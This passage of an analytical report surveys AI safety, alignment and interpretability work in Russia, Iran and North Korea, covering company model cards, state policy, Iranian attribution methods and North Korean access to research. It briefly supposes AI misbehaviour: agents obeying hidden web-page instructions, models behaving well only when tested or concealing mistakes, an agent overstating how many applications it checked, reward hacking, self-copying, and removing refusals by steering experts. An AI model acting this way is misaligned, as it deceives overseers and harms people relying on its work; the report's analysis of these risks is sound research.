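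| Published safety results | ruHHH scores in 2025; none on the GigaChat 3.5 card | Not found | Not found |

Yandex's column needs the most caution because it describes a base model, which only continues text. Developers normally add refusals later, so their absence here is weak evidence about the Alice assistant. Some safety methods do apply to base models, such as removing material about biological weapons from the training data. Yandex describes many filters for quality, duplication and subject, but none for dangerous material.

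CyberMetric, a set of questions about cybersecurity, is the only test Sber uses that resembles an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Sber treats it as an ordinary measure of knowledge, on which a higher score is better. An evaluator looking for danger would test whether the model could break into a computer and ask what the company would do if it could.

MERA is a leaderboard based on a suite of Russian tests that includes ruHHH. MERA's *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026) ranks Sber's model 22nd overall, 20th on recognising hate speech, 27th on ruHHH and 65th on ruEthics, a test of moral judgement. MERA is not fully independent of Sber, because Alena Fenogenova, first author on the paper that introduced MERA, also supervised and coordinated research for the GigaChat paper.

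Some of the Russian models' refusals probably came from the Chinese models they were built on. Yandex and T-Bank started from Qwen3 chat models that Alibaba had already trained to decline some requests. T-Bank's T-pro may also have acquired refusals from its Qwen and DeepSeek teacher models. But later training can weaken refusals unintentionally, and neither company has published a test comparing refusals before and after its own training.

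Sber also puts what it calls a "censorship filter" on its paid API. Anyone who downloads the open weights gets the model without it. T-Bank's public demonstration has no separate filter and relies only on what the model has learned.

### Does commercial value explain the pattern?

Companies may adopt safety methods that also improve a product or keep it lawful, and neglect those that only guard against rare or future failures. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. The *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra* card uses the heading "Alignment" for all training after the base model, and Sber credits the newest stage with gains in following instructions and in head-to-head comparisons with other models. Mamedov and colleagues list as a limitation that they aligned their models to write "long and aesthetically pleasing chat responses".

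Yandex has also worked on reliability. The Alice AI Team found that irrelevant documents lowered the model's factual scores by 30–40%, and reduced the loss to 10% by including such documents in training. Given the number of an article in Russian law, the model correctly reproduced the text only 6% of the time, so the company collected more legal texts and checked the citations in its synthetic data. People who ask Alice about their rights will notice a wrong answer, but they are much less likely to notice if a model behaves well only when it expects to be checked.

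Commercial value explains some of the omissions from company reports less well. Sber and Yandex both train agents, systems that use software to carry out tasks, and test how well the agents deal with simulated customers and services. Such an agent may read a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker and obey them. A bank has an obvious commercial interest in preventing this, yet neither company reports a test for it. They may keep the results private for security reasons, or they may not have run such tests yet.

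A few signs also suggest interest in safety beyond its commercial value. Sber and T-Bank employees have written interpretability papers, and the GigaChat paper offers code for controlling which experts a model uses and credits one contributor with "expert interpretations". The GigaChat work is the closest thing to interpretability research on a released model in any of the three companies' reports, though it may have served mainly to make the experts more efficient. The ruHHH scores show that Sber was willing to publish safety results, but they are weaker evidence because the test is part of MERA, which Sber had good reason to use anyway.

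Imitation could also explain much of this pattern. The technical reports on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 mostly cover architecture, training and capability scores, and a Russian team that follows them may copy their priorities. However, DeepSeek published a safety evaluation with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper in September 2025, and Sber's model card from July 2026 still had none. One omission isn't proof, but it suggests that Russian companies choose what to copy even from laboratories they admire.

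Commercial value therefore seems to explain what the companies adopt better than it explains what they leave out. Habit, secrecy or a shortage of people could also explain the gaps. Unfamiliarity with the methods is a less likely explanation at Sber or T-Bank, where some staff publish in the field.

### What Russian policy means by safety

The Russian word *bezopasnost* means both safety and security, and state policy on AI emphasizes security more. It usually gives priority to the risks that an attacker might interfere with a system, that a foreign supplier might switch it off, or that it might produce something illegal. Alignment research is about whether a system might pursue the wrong aim when no attacker is present.

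The centre for trusted AI at ISP RAS is the closest thing Russia has to a public safety institute. It opened in 2021 with state support, and its research topics include altered inputs that fool a model, poisoned training data, and weaknesses in machine-learning software. This work is closer to computer security than to testing a chatbot for deception, but some of it is useful for alignment. Methods for finding a planted backdoor, such as a sleeper agent's hidden trigger, may also help to find a model that has learned by itself to behave differently when tested. The centre has also worked on interpretability, through its part in AIRI's study of reasoning features.

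The consortium for research on AI security, formed in 2024, leans towards information security. ISP RAS's partners in it include the Academy of Cryptography and a national technology centre for digital cryptography. Such bodies have far more experience with protecting data and certifying software than with studying what a model is trying to do. They could still contribute to alignment, because a laboratory that suspects its model of trying to copy itself elsewhere needs good computer security.

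Russia's AI ethics code, which Sber, Yandex and other companies launched in 2021, comes closer to the concerns of alignment researchers. Most of it deals with subjects such as discrimination, privacy and human responsibility, but one clause concerns AI that improves itself. It encourages developers to cooperate in identifying ways of creating "strong" AI and preventing the threats it might pose, and calls for the state to control its use. The code is voluntary and includes no test for whether a company is close to building such a system. The three companies' reports give no sign that the clause has affected how they train or release models.

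The draft AI law includes rules on bypassing an AI system's built-in controls. Such rules mainly address people who trick a chatbot into answering a forbidden question or remove a downloaded model's refusals. They overlap with alignment to the extent that they give developers a reason to build controls that are hard to bypass. They would do little about a model that bypassed a control on its own, because a model can't be fined. They might also hinder interpretability research. Researchers routinely suppress a model's refusals to study how refusal works, and a law without a clear exception for them could make some useful experiments legally risky.

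Procurement rules are meant to provide another kind of security, independence from foreign suppliers. State bodies must generally buy from a register of Russian software where it offers a suitable product. The Russia Program explains that for a decade the register's criteria did not restrict open-source code from abroad. New requirements in March 2026 introduced separate criteria for AI software and made companies disclose licence payments to foreigners, but open Chinese models usually involve no such payments. A model running on a Russian server cannot be switched off from Beijing, but hosting it there does not change how it behaves. A company could satisfy every ownership rule and still pass on a fault that came with the weights.

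Political control of AI models uses many of the same techniques as alignment, but for a largely different purpose. Russian law punishes "discrediting" the armed forces and spreading what the authorities call false information about them, so a chatbot that talks frankly about the war in Ukraine can get its owner into trouble. A company can block such answers with an external filter or train the model to avoid them, using the same kind of preference pairs that teach it to be polite. But training a model to mislead people on one subject works against the honesty that many alignment researchers also want from models.

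Mamedov and colleagues write that their research should not contribute to censorship, and in the same paragraph offer the "censorship filter" as a safeguard. They say it protects against inappropriate content and don't mention politics. The filter could block both bomb-making instructions and criticism of the government, and an outsider who sees only that a request failed may not be able to tell which rule it broke.

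### Whether models behind the frontier need these tests

Sber has a reasonable argument for doing less safety work than Anthropic or OpenAI, because anyone could download a comparable Chinese model, DeepSeek V3.2, months before GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. In Sber's own comparison, GigaChat averages 60.1 across 15 tests and DeepSeek averages 61.0. IT Brief UK reported that Sber claims only to come close to DeepSeek on several measures. GigaChat probably can't help someone make a biological weapon if DeepSeek can't, and anyone DeepSeek can help has little reason to wait for GigaChat. A thorough test takes biologists, secure facilities and money, and would be unlikely to change what is available to a criminal.

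The argument is weaker when a model improves quickly. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, Sber's score rose from 8.6% for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra to 42.6% for version 3.5. On a test of agents dealing with customers, it rose from 41.9% to 68.7%. The programming benchmark has known flaws, and neither score is impressive by the standards of the best closed models. But a company that waits until it reaches the frontier could have very little time to learn how to test.

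A more serious problem is that harmful behaviour doesn't depend only on general capability, because each developer adds its own data and training and can introduce its own faults. The Alice AI Team gives a harmless example. It trained a model on synthetic questions and answers, showed it that Pushkin was born in 1799, and then asked for various writers' ages. The model answered with birth years for the dead writers and ages for the living ones. It had picked this up from the training data, where answers about age routinely included dates. The team rewrote the data in more varied forms, and the problem disappeared in the examples it tried.

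Yandex found this fault because anyone can check a writer's age. An unintended pattern in the data could similarly lead a model to conceal its mistakes, which would be harder to notice. Tests of Qwen or DeepSeek would not reveal this tendency, because only the Russian model would have it.

How a company uses a model also affects the risk. GigaChat is unlikely to take over the world, given the niche that Kiselev describes, but an agent in a bank or a ministry can do damage without being highly capable. It might report checking a thousand applications when it had checked fifty, and an official who trusted it could refuse people benefits for months before anyone found out.

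Sber and T-Bank can justify leaving the most expensive tests for weapons-related skills to the makers of stronger open models, provided that someone runs those tests. They have much less excuse for not testing their own agents for deception. Petri and Inspect are free, open models can serve as the auditor and judge, and a few hundred simulated conversations would cost almost nothing compared with training a model of 432 billion parameters.

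## Iran and North Korea

A group in Tehran was publishing interpretability research at leading conferences well before the Moscow groups trained their sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Most of its members have since left Iran. Those who stayed depend on an internet connection that the government sometimes cuts, and in 2026 American and Israeli aircraft bombed some of the country's universities. North Korean researchers have never had open internet access. The main surveys of their AI work describe plenty of applied research but nothing on alignment or interpretability.

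### How two Iranian methods traced the influence of words

To find out which words led a language model to classify a film review as negative, for example, researchers used to look at the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly it draws on one word when processing another. These weights can mislead, because a word may get a large weight and still pass on almost nothing. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) proposed a better measure in *GlobEnc*. All four authors worked at Iranian institutions at the time.

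In each layer, the model makes a new list of numbers for every word by adding together contributions from all the words. GlobEnc measures the length of each contribution. It also takes account of two other things that happen in a layer: the model carries the old list forward (the residual connection) and rescales the result twice (normalisation). If $N_\ell$ is the table of these lengths for layer $\ell$, the total influence up to that layer is

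$$R_\ell = N_\ell R_{\ell-1}$$

Multiplying the tables captures indirect influence. If "not" affects "good" in the first layer and "good" affects the final decision in the second, the result attributes part of the decision to "not".

The group compared its scores with a slower method based on gradients, which measures how much the output would change if the numbers for each word changed slightly. A rank correlation of 1 means that both methods put the words in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated:

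| What the score includes | Film reviews | Pairs of sentences | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Lengths of the contributions | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Lengths and residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Including only the first normalisation ruined the agreement, and adding the second restored it, so an analysis that covers more of the model isn't always more accurate. Agreement with gradients is also an imperfect test, because studies that the same researchers cited a year later cast doubt on gradient methods.

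Their second method corrected a weakness in the first. Two words can push a model hard in opposite directions and cancel each other out, yet a measure of length would rate both as important. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, therefore kept each word's whole contribution, including its direction, from the first layer to the last:

$$x_i = \sum_k x_{i \leftarrow k}$$

Here $x_i$ is the model's list of numbers for word $i$, and $x_{i \leftarrow k}$ is the part of it that comes from word $k$.

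This is difficult because each layer also applies a curved function $f$, and $f$ of a sum is not the sum of $f$ of the parts. The group replaced the curve with a straight line from the origin to the point the model had reached, with slope $f(x)/x$. For example, suppose $x = 2$, made up of 3 from one word and −1 from another. The function in BERT, the model they studied, gives about 1.95, so the slope is about 0.98 and the two words get roughly 2.93 and −0.98. These shares add up to 1.95, but so would other ways of dividing the total, so they are more a reasonable convention than a discovery about the model.

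DecompX gives every word a positive or negative score for each possible answer. It did better than the earlier methods on standard tests of faithfulness, which typically remove the highest-scoring words and check whether the model's answer changes.

Both are older methods that explain decisions by small text classifiers. Most later research has used SAEs and circuits to study models that generate text. Circuit tracing, the technique in Anthropic's open library, similarly divides an output into contributions that add up.

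The work needed so little equipment that chip controls would not have stopped it. For GlobEnc, the group used Google's freely available BERT, software from Hugging Face and an Nvidia 3070 gaming graphics card. All the weight-based and length-based methods together took five seconds to score 256 reviews, while one of the gradient calculations took about two hours.

### Where the authors went

By the time DecompX appeared, Modarressi was at LMU Munich, and the paper listed his co-authors in Tehran. Mohsen Fayyaz later moved to the University of California, Los Angeles, and Mohammad Taher Pilehvar to Cardiff University. Of the four people who wrote GlobEnc, only Yadollah Yaghoobzadeh kept a post in Iran, at the University of Tehran.

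Hosein Mohebbi, who had written other papers with Modarressi and Pilehvar, went to Tilburg University in the Netherlands. There he helped develop Value Zeroing, which erases what a word passes on to the other words and measures how much the model's representations of them change. Modarressi, who was in a different country by then, joined colleagues in publishing a criticism of how Mohebbi had tested the method on whole models.

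Fayyaz and Modarressi have also moved closer to alignment research since leaving. In 2025 they and several American and German colleagues published a way to steer mixture-of-experts models by switching individual experts on or off. They could make a model refuse more harmful requests or remove much of its resistance to them, depending on which experts they chose. The method applies to the type of model that Sber and Yandex now build. Students in Tehran can still read the paper, as anyone there can, but they can no longer learn the method directly from Fayyaz and Modarressi.

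One small group lost most of its members within a few years. These few careers don't show how many Iranian AI researchers leave, especially since people who write successful papers are the most likely to get offers abroad. Emigration has also sometimes helped Iran. Yaghoobzadeh earned his doctorate in the Munich group that Modarressi later joined, and Pilehvar worked at Cambridge. Both then took posts in Iran and trained students there.

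That cycle depends on people traveling. In June 2025 the United States suspended entry for most Iranians, including new students. Iranians with valid visas could stay, but an Iranian at an American university whose visa has expired now risks losing their place by going home to lecture. Germany, Britain and the Netherlands have no such ban, so the suspension may mainly move Iranian students to Europe. That is a loss for those who want to study alignment, because so many of the specialists are in California.

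### Robustness and Persian safety tests

Sharif University of Technology, Iran's best-known engineering school, has a group that studies robustness, meaning whether a model still behaves properly when its input is unusual or tampered with. At NeurIPS 2024, Hossein Mirzaei, Mohammad Hossein Rohban and colleagues presented a way to find backdoors in image classifiers. A classifier with a backdoor works normally until an image contains a hidden trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner.

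The group's method works without knowledge of the trigger. It takes pictures unlike those the classifier was trained to recognise, alters them slightly to raise the classifier's confidence, and measures how far the confidence rises. A backdoor tends to leave blind spots where confidence is unusually easy to raise, so a large rise is a warning sign. The problem resembles that of sleeper agents, but a method for pictures won't necessarily work on a model that writes text. Mirzaei has since moved to EPFL in Switzerland.

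Iranian researchers have also published safety tests for language models. In 2025 Zahra Pourbahman and colleagues, including Mahdieh Soleymani Baghshah of Sharif, released ELAB, a set of Persian tests of safety, fairness and social norms. They translated several foreign datasets, including Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of people's attempts to get harmful answers from a model. They also wrote new questions, some about content that is harmful or forbidden in Iranian culture.

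ELAB is good evidence that researchers in Iran can both obtain and use safety research. A high score on its new questions is harder to interpret, because a model may earn one by refusing to help with violence or by respecting local taboos, some of which are also law in Iran. Like Sber's ruHHH test, ELAB wouldn't detect a model that behaved well only when it expected a test.

Publishing this kind of work may get harder. Biometric Update's *Iran rolls out AI platform prototype amid facial recognition surveillance accusations* reports that several governments have sanctioned Sharif. The NeurIPS rule would exclude the university's researchers if the US Treasury treated it as an SDN.

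### When the connection fails

Iran's government can cut most of the country off from the global internet while a domestic network keeps running. It did so for about a week in November 2019, and again during the war with Israel in June 2025 and the protests of January 2026. During these shutdowns, researchers in Iran can't download papers, code or model weights from abroad, or write to co-authors in other countries.

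A short shutdown does limited damage to interpretability experiments. BERT takes up less than half a gigabyte, and a small version of Gemma with some of its SAEs fits easily on a portable drive. A student who downloaded everything they needed in December could have worked through January. It is harder to prepare for losing contact with other people. Conferences often give authors about a week to answer their reviewers, and a group that is offline that week may have its paper rejected. Repeated shutdowns also make Iranians less attractive as research partners, since foreign colleagues can't be sure when they will get a reply.

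Iranian officials have planned for these internet interruptions in developing domestic AI. In March 2025, Iran unveiled a prototype of a national AI platform. According to Biometric Update, Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads the institute leading the project, said that the platform used no foreign company's API and would keep working without the global internet. This would let people keep using finished models during an interruption, but it would do much less for researchers, who need access to other people's new work.

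### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel began their offensive against Iran on 28 February 2026, and in early April a strike hit Sharif's campus. *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (News, 2026), which relays the Iranian agency Fars, identified the target as a data centre that supported the national AI platform and thousands of other digital services. The platform could keep working if the country's foreign connections were cut, but it still depended on buildings that were vulnerable to air strikes.

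Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) reports that Sharif University's president, Masoud Tajrishi, said the centre had spent two years training Persian language models and had served hundreds of Iranian companies. He said Sharif had to develop this knowledge at home because sanctions had stopped Iran from getting it abroad. His explanation is hard to accept as a general claim, because the basic methods for adapting a model to Persian are public, but it is more plausible for hardware, paid services and advice from experienced engineers.

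Tajrishi believes the attackers wanted to keep Iran from mastering AI. Israeli officials reportedly described the target as part of Iran's military research, but Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) notes that Israel had released no detailed evidence about particular facilities there. Both accounts could be partly true, since the same processors can support both chatbots and weapons projects.

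Nobody died on the campus, where teaching had moved online. Satellite pictures still showed the damage on 12 June. Sharif's president put its losses at $48.8 million in Azattyk's *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди* and at about $53 million in Al Jazeera's account. Other strikes hit a photonics laboratory at Shahid Beheshti University and a satellite laboratory at Iran University of Science and Technology, where Modarressi was working when he wrote GlobEnc. Iran's science minister said at least 30 universities had been damaged.

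A larger official figure comes from the state broadcaster Press TV, whose *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) puts the damage to scientific and higher education centres at more than 33 trillion tomans, or about $1.9 billion. The loss in dollars may be several times smaller, because that conversion uses a rate of roughly 17,000 tomans to the dollar, and the open-market rate had already passed 100,000 in 2025.

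The bombing probably did more immediate harm to capability work than to interpretability. Training a large Persian model requires a data centre, while a study like GlobEnc requires one gaming graphics card, which a professor can keep at home. In the longer term, interpretability may suffer more, because a damaged university with little money gives its best students another reason to leave, and the field has only a handful of specialists.

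### What Iranian models are built on

Official descriptions of the national platform contradict each other. In CISTC's *Iran to launch open-source AI platform with government support*, the vice president for science, Hossein Afshin, describes a strategy of localising successful global models. CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements* calls the platform entirely indigenous, even though CISTC is part of his office's network. The first description is more believable, at least for the language models, because adapting a model is much cheaper than building one from scratch and calling the result indigenous is politically useful.

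Most of the better-documented Persian models are built on foreign models. Researchers at the University of Tehran made PersianMind by adding 10,000 Persian tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and training it further, largely on Persian text. The Iranian company Part built its Dorna model on Llama 3. Like the Russian models built on Qwen, these models may have inherited some refusals from their base models.

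*IbnSina-3B* is an exception. Its developers, who may or may not work in Iran, describe it as trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens, mostly Persian, and note that most other Persian models adapt one that learned English first. With 3 billion parameters, the training would take roughly

$$6 \cdot (3\times10^9) \cdot 10^{11} = 1.8\times10^{21}$$

operations, or about three weeks on eight A100 processors at 40% of their top speed. A small company or a well-equipped university could manage that. The result is correspondingly modest. The developers tell users not to rely on the model for facts, advice, mathematics or code, and to check anything that matters. This is useful honesty about reliability, though a warning is not a safety test.

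The Iranian record is therefore weakest on whether anyone uses the research. CISTC lists the national platform's aims as faster development, lower costs and better scalability, reliability and security. The platform's developers don't seem to have published results on ELAB or any similar test. Lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, since Sharif is involved in the platform and a Sharif professor helped write ELAB. The war may better explain the absence of any results due after February 2026.

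### What gets into North Korea

Iranian students can usually reach foreign research with a browser and perhaps a VPN, but North Korean students normally have only Kwangmyong, a domestic network separate from the internet. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North using generative AI to train hackers, conduct research, experts say* (2025) cites an estimate by Martyn Williams of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, that North Korea has 6.5 to 7 million mobile subscribers, about one person in four. Their phones have games, payments and language lessons, but little or no access to the internet. The phones can also take screenshots automatically and watermark files to let the authorities trace who shared them, which makes people unlikely to share alignment papers casually.

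Foreign research reaches selected institutions in North Korea. *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published by 38 North, a Stimson Center project that monitors the country, describes a 2022 article in the domestic journal *Information Science* that cites a Chinese study of simulated air combat from an IEEE conference. Money Today's *"정신 노동까지 대신한다"…북한 최고 엘리트가 개발한 AI 봤더니* (2026) reports on a talk by Choi Hyun-kyu, a specialist at a South Korean science institute. According to Choi, North Korea imports foreign open-source models and adapts them extensively, and researchers at Kim Il Sung University analysed the structure of ChatGPT and Llama, then published a paper in 2025 on making training more efficient. For ChatGPT, they presumably relied on what OpenAI had published about its earlier models.

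The *Information Science* article raises an alignment problem of its own. Its authors used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, to control a side in a simulated battle. The reward depended on victory, on the proportion of shells that hit the enemy, and on how much of the battle the agent survived. Suppose the three counted equally:

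$$r = V + \frac{\text{hits}}{\text{shots}} + \frac{\text{time survived}}{\text{length of battle}}$$

where $V$ is 1 for a victory and 0 otherwise. An agent that hits with one careful shot and then hides until the end scores $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$. One that attacks with an even chance of winning, hits with 40% of its shells and survives for three-quarters of the battle on average scores $0.5 + 0.4 + 0.75 = 1.65$. The agent would learn to hide, which is hardly what a general wants. Alignment researchers call this reward hacking. The North Korean authors may have avoided it by giving victory more weight, but anyone who designs such a reward has a practical reason to read about the problem.

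A few North Koreans have used closed American models. *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* (Jung, 2025) describes a propaganda video in which members of an AI institute at Kim Il Sung University look at a program called "GPT-4 Real Case: Writing". The video doesn't prove that they had a live connection to ChatGPT. Park Min-ju, a South Korean professor, said at a conference covered by Korea JoongAng Daily that the state very probably lets hackers and elite technicians use ChatGPT under surveillance.

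Better evidence comes from the AI companies. Exame's *Coreia do Norte apresenta chatbot que proíbe perguntas sobre política* (2026) notes that OpenAI banned accounts linked to North Korea in February 2025. That August, Anthropic reported that people connected with the country had used Claude to fraudulently get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. These users evidently had good internet access and some technical skill, but the state had them earning money, and probably nobody asked them to collect interpretability papers.

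### Teachers abroad and the limits on them

North Korean researchers have to get most knowledge that isn't written down from people in China. 38 North's *North Korea’s International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) found 161 publications from 2017 to 2023 that had North Korean authors and might involve AI. About 70 had Chinese co-authors. Partners included several universities in north-east China, among them the Harbin Institute of Technology, which also works with Skoltech. Links with other countries were limited and sometimes nominal, such as a joint summary of an event.

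Ryongho Jon, for example, took his doctorate at Northeastern University in China, where Zhanshan Wang is a professor. In 2016 and 2017 the two published papers on using neural networks to control electric motors without sensors, written with a professor in Pyongyang and a researcher in Detroit. Chinese foundations funded the work. A doctorate gives someone several years of daily advice, which is much closer to a residential alignment fellowship than reading papers is, though the advice in this case was about motors.

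UN Security Council Resolution 2321 suspended scientific cooperation with North Korea in 2016 but allows exceptions. In nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing, a UN committee must approve each project in advance. In most other fields, the partner's government may decide that a project won't help North Korea's weapons programmes, and must then notify the committee.

A joint paper on interpreting language models could therefore be lawful if China, for example, made that decision and gave notice. Teaching is restricted separately by Resolution 2270, from March 2016, which bars specialised training of North Koreans in subjects that could help their nuclear and missile programmes. It lists advanced computer simulation and related computer science among those subjects. A cautious university would probably refuse a North Korean student without waiting for full legal advice. Some of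 the papers that 38 North found, including the work on motors, may have come from projects that began before these rules.

North Korea is also seeking to cooperate with Russia on AI. In July 2025 Kim Kwang-hyok, who directs the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, told a pro-Pyongyang newspaper in Japan that the country was sending students, trainees and researchers to Russia and elsewhere for this purpose. He acknowledged that UN sanctions made this difficult, according to KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia*. A former South Korean diplomat quoted by The Moscow Times (2025) doubted that Russia could help much, because it has to import advanced chips itself.

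A shortage of chips matters less for interpretability, which needs few of them. Some people in Moscow can train sparse autoencoders and teach students to do it, so a North Korean at the right university could learn there without North Korea importing any chips. There is no sign that any has. The North Korean government chooses which students go abroad and what they study, so it would first have to want a student to learn interpretability.

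### The Fountain of Wisdom

North Korea's first publicly promoted chatbot gives some idea of what its developers want to control. Kim Il Sung University's AI institute developed "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom" with Phurunhanul, a company that also makes smartphones. They showed it at a technology exhibition in Pyongyang in October 2026, and state television broadcast pictures of it the following month. It answers in Korean and English. The screen showed earlier questions about game-development software and what to take for a headache.

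The developers warn users to ask only about science and technology. New Atlas' *North Korea launches its own chatbot known as Fountain of Wisdom* quotes 38 North's translation: "Do not ask questions with socio-political content or uncultured questions." Users alone are responsible for any malicious use. Before answering, the system sorts each question into a type, such as "factual knowledge question". Williams thinks this step could also block unwelcome subjects, but the demonstration didn't include a forbidden question, so outsiders don't know whether it does.

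A banner at the exhibition advertised generative AI in "our style", a phrase that usually means made in North Korea. Williams nevertheless thinks the developers probably adapted a foreign open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen. If that guess is right, some refusal training has probably reached North Korea in the model's weights. If the base is Gemma 2 or Gemma 3, someone in Pyongyang with an internet connection could download Gemma Scope's SAEs to study the model.

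The visible safeguards don't require any of that. A warning and a question filter control what people ask, but they don't affect whether the model's answers are true, and a user with a headache needs a true answer more than a politically harmless one. An observer can also learn very little about the model's quality from an interface that looks like ChatGPT's.

North Korea's other AI projects suggest similar priorities. Choi said researchers claim to have cut weather-forecasting errors by 20–30%, though he thinks the country's performance claims need checking. Developers are also working on crop diseases and lung diagnosis, and schools have introduced a system that reads pupils' faces to judge their emotions and attention. *北, 올해 '최우수 정보기술' 10개 선정...인공지능(AI) 두각* (Lee, 2026) reports that in November 2026 state media honoured Kim Il Sung University's AI institute for generative AI suited to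 the country's conditions. NK Insider's *North Korea isn’t building the next ChatGPT. It’s building something else* concludes that the government sees AI mainly as a tool for national development.

### What the missing papers can show

38 North's studies cover North Korean research on motors, text recognition, speech, remote sensing, cryptocurrency, textiles and many other subjects, but mention no North Korean paper on alignment or interpretability. This is some evidence that such work is rare or absent there, though it is weaker evidence than it seems.

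The number of papers is very small. On the Georgetown figures, about 3% of AI articles concern safety in a broad sense. If a tenth of those dealt with alignment or interpretability and North Koreans were as interested as everyone else, each of their papers would have a 0.3% chance of being one. The chance of finding none among 161 would be

$$(1 - 0.003)^{161} \approx 0.62$$

An average level of interest would therefore produce no such paper more often than not.

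The search could also have missed a relevant paper. 38 North took its roughly 800 search terms from North Korean technical standards of the early 2000s and the index of an AI textbook, so they are unlikely to include terms such as "sparse autoencoder". It searched an international database that omits domestic journals such as *Information Science*, where a Korean-language paper would be most likely to appear. The data end in 2023, before much of the current research on language models. A military laboratory that studied how to keep an AI system under control might well not publish its work.

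The papers written with Chinese colleagues are slightly more informative about demand, because their authors had contact with people who could read whatever they liked. The subjects they chose or accepted were industrial. But a visiting student generally works on what the supervisor has a grant for, and few Chinese engineering professors were studying alignment in 2017. The papers on motors therefore don't prove that these students would have declined to study deception in language models.

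North Korean scientists do study safety in other fields. Two at Kim Il Sung University used a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by imitating mutation and selection, to find safer arrangements of fuel in a nuclear reactor. According to 38 North, a good arrangement keeps fuel rods from overheating and also increases the power output. Similarly, safety work at Russian companies is easiest to find when it also improves the product. Overheating is also a familiar danger in reactors, whereas officials who have only just acquired a chatbot may not see the danger in one that deceives its developers.

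### Different obstacles

Iranian researchers have had both the interest and the skill, and nobody had to persuade them that the subject mattered. They ran experiments for interpretability papers on a gaming graphics card, found backdoors in classifiers and translated Anthropic's safety data into Persian. But too few of them stay in Iran, and those who do lack a reliable internet connection. An end to shutdowns and easier travel would probably help within a year or two, because Yaghoobzadeh and others are still there to teach and the emigrants know whom to contact.

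The first obstacle in North Korea is contact with the outside world. In *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI*, a defector who had worked as a programmer told NK Insider that the country's problems would be international exchange, internet access and high-performance hardware. The first two are forms of contact, and interpretability research can be done with little high-performance hardware. Choi rates the mathematical ability of North Korean researchers highly, so a few of them could probably learn to train SAEs from a good collection of papers and code on a hard drive.

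It is much less certain that they would want to. The state has shown that it wants control over what a chatbot discusses, and the battle simulation required an agent that would pursue the right goal. Both could lead to an interest in alignment research, though neither amounts to one. Until researchers there can read freely, their silence on the subject will be poor evidence that they don't care about it.
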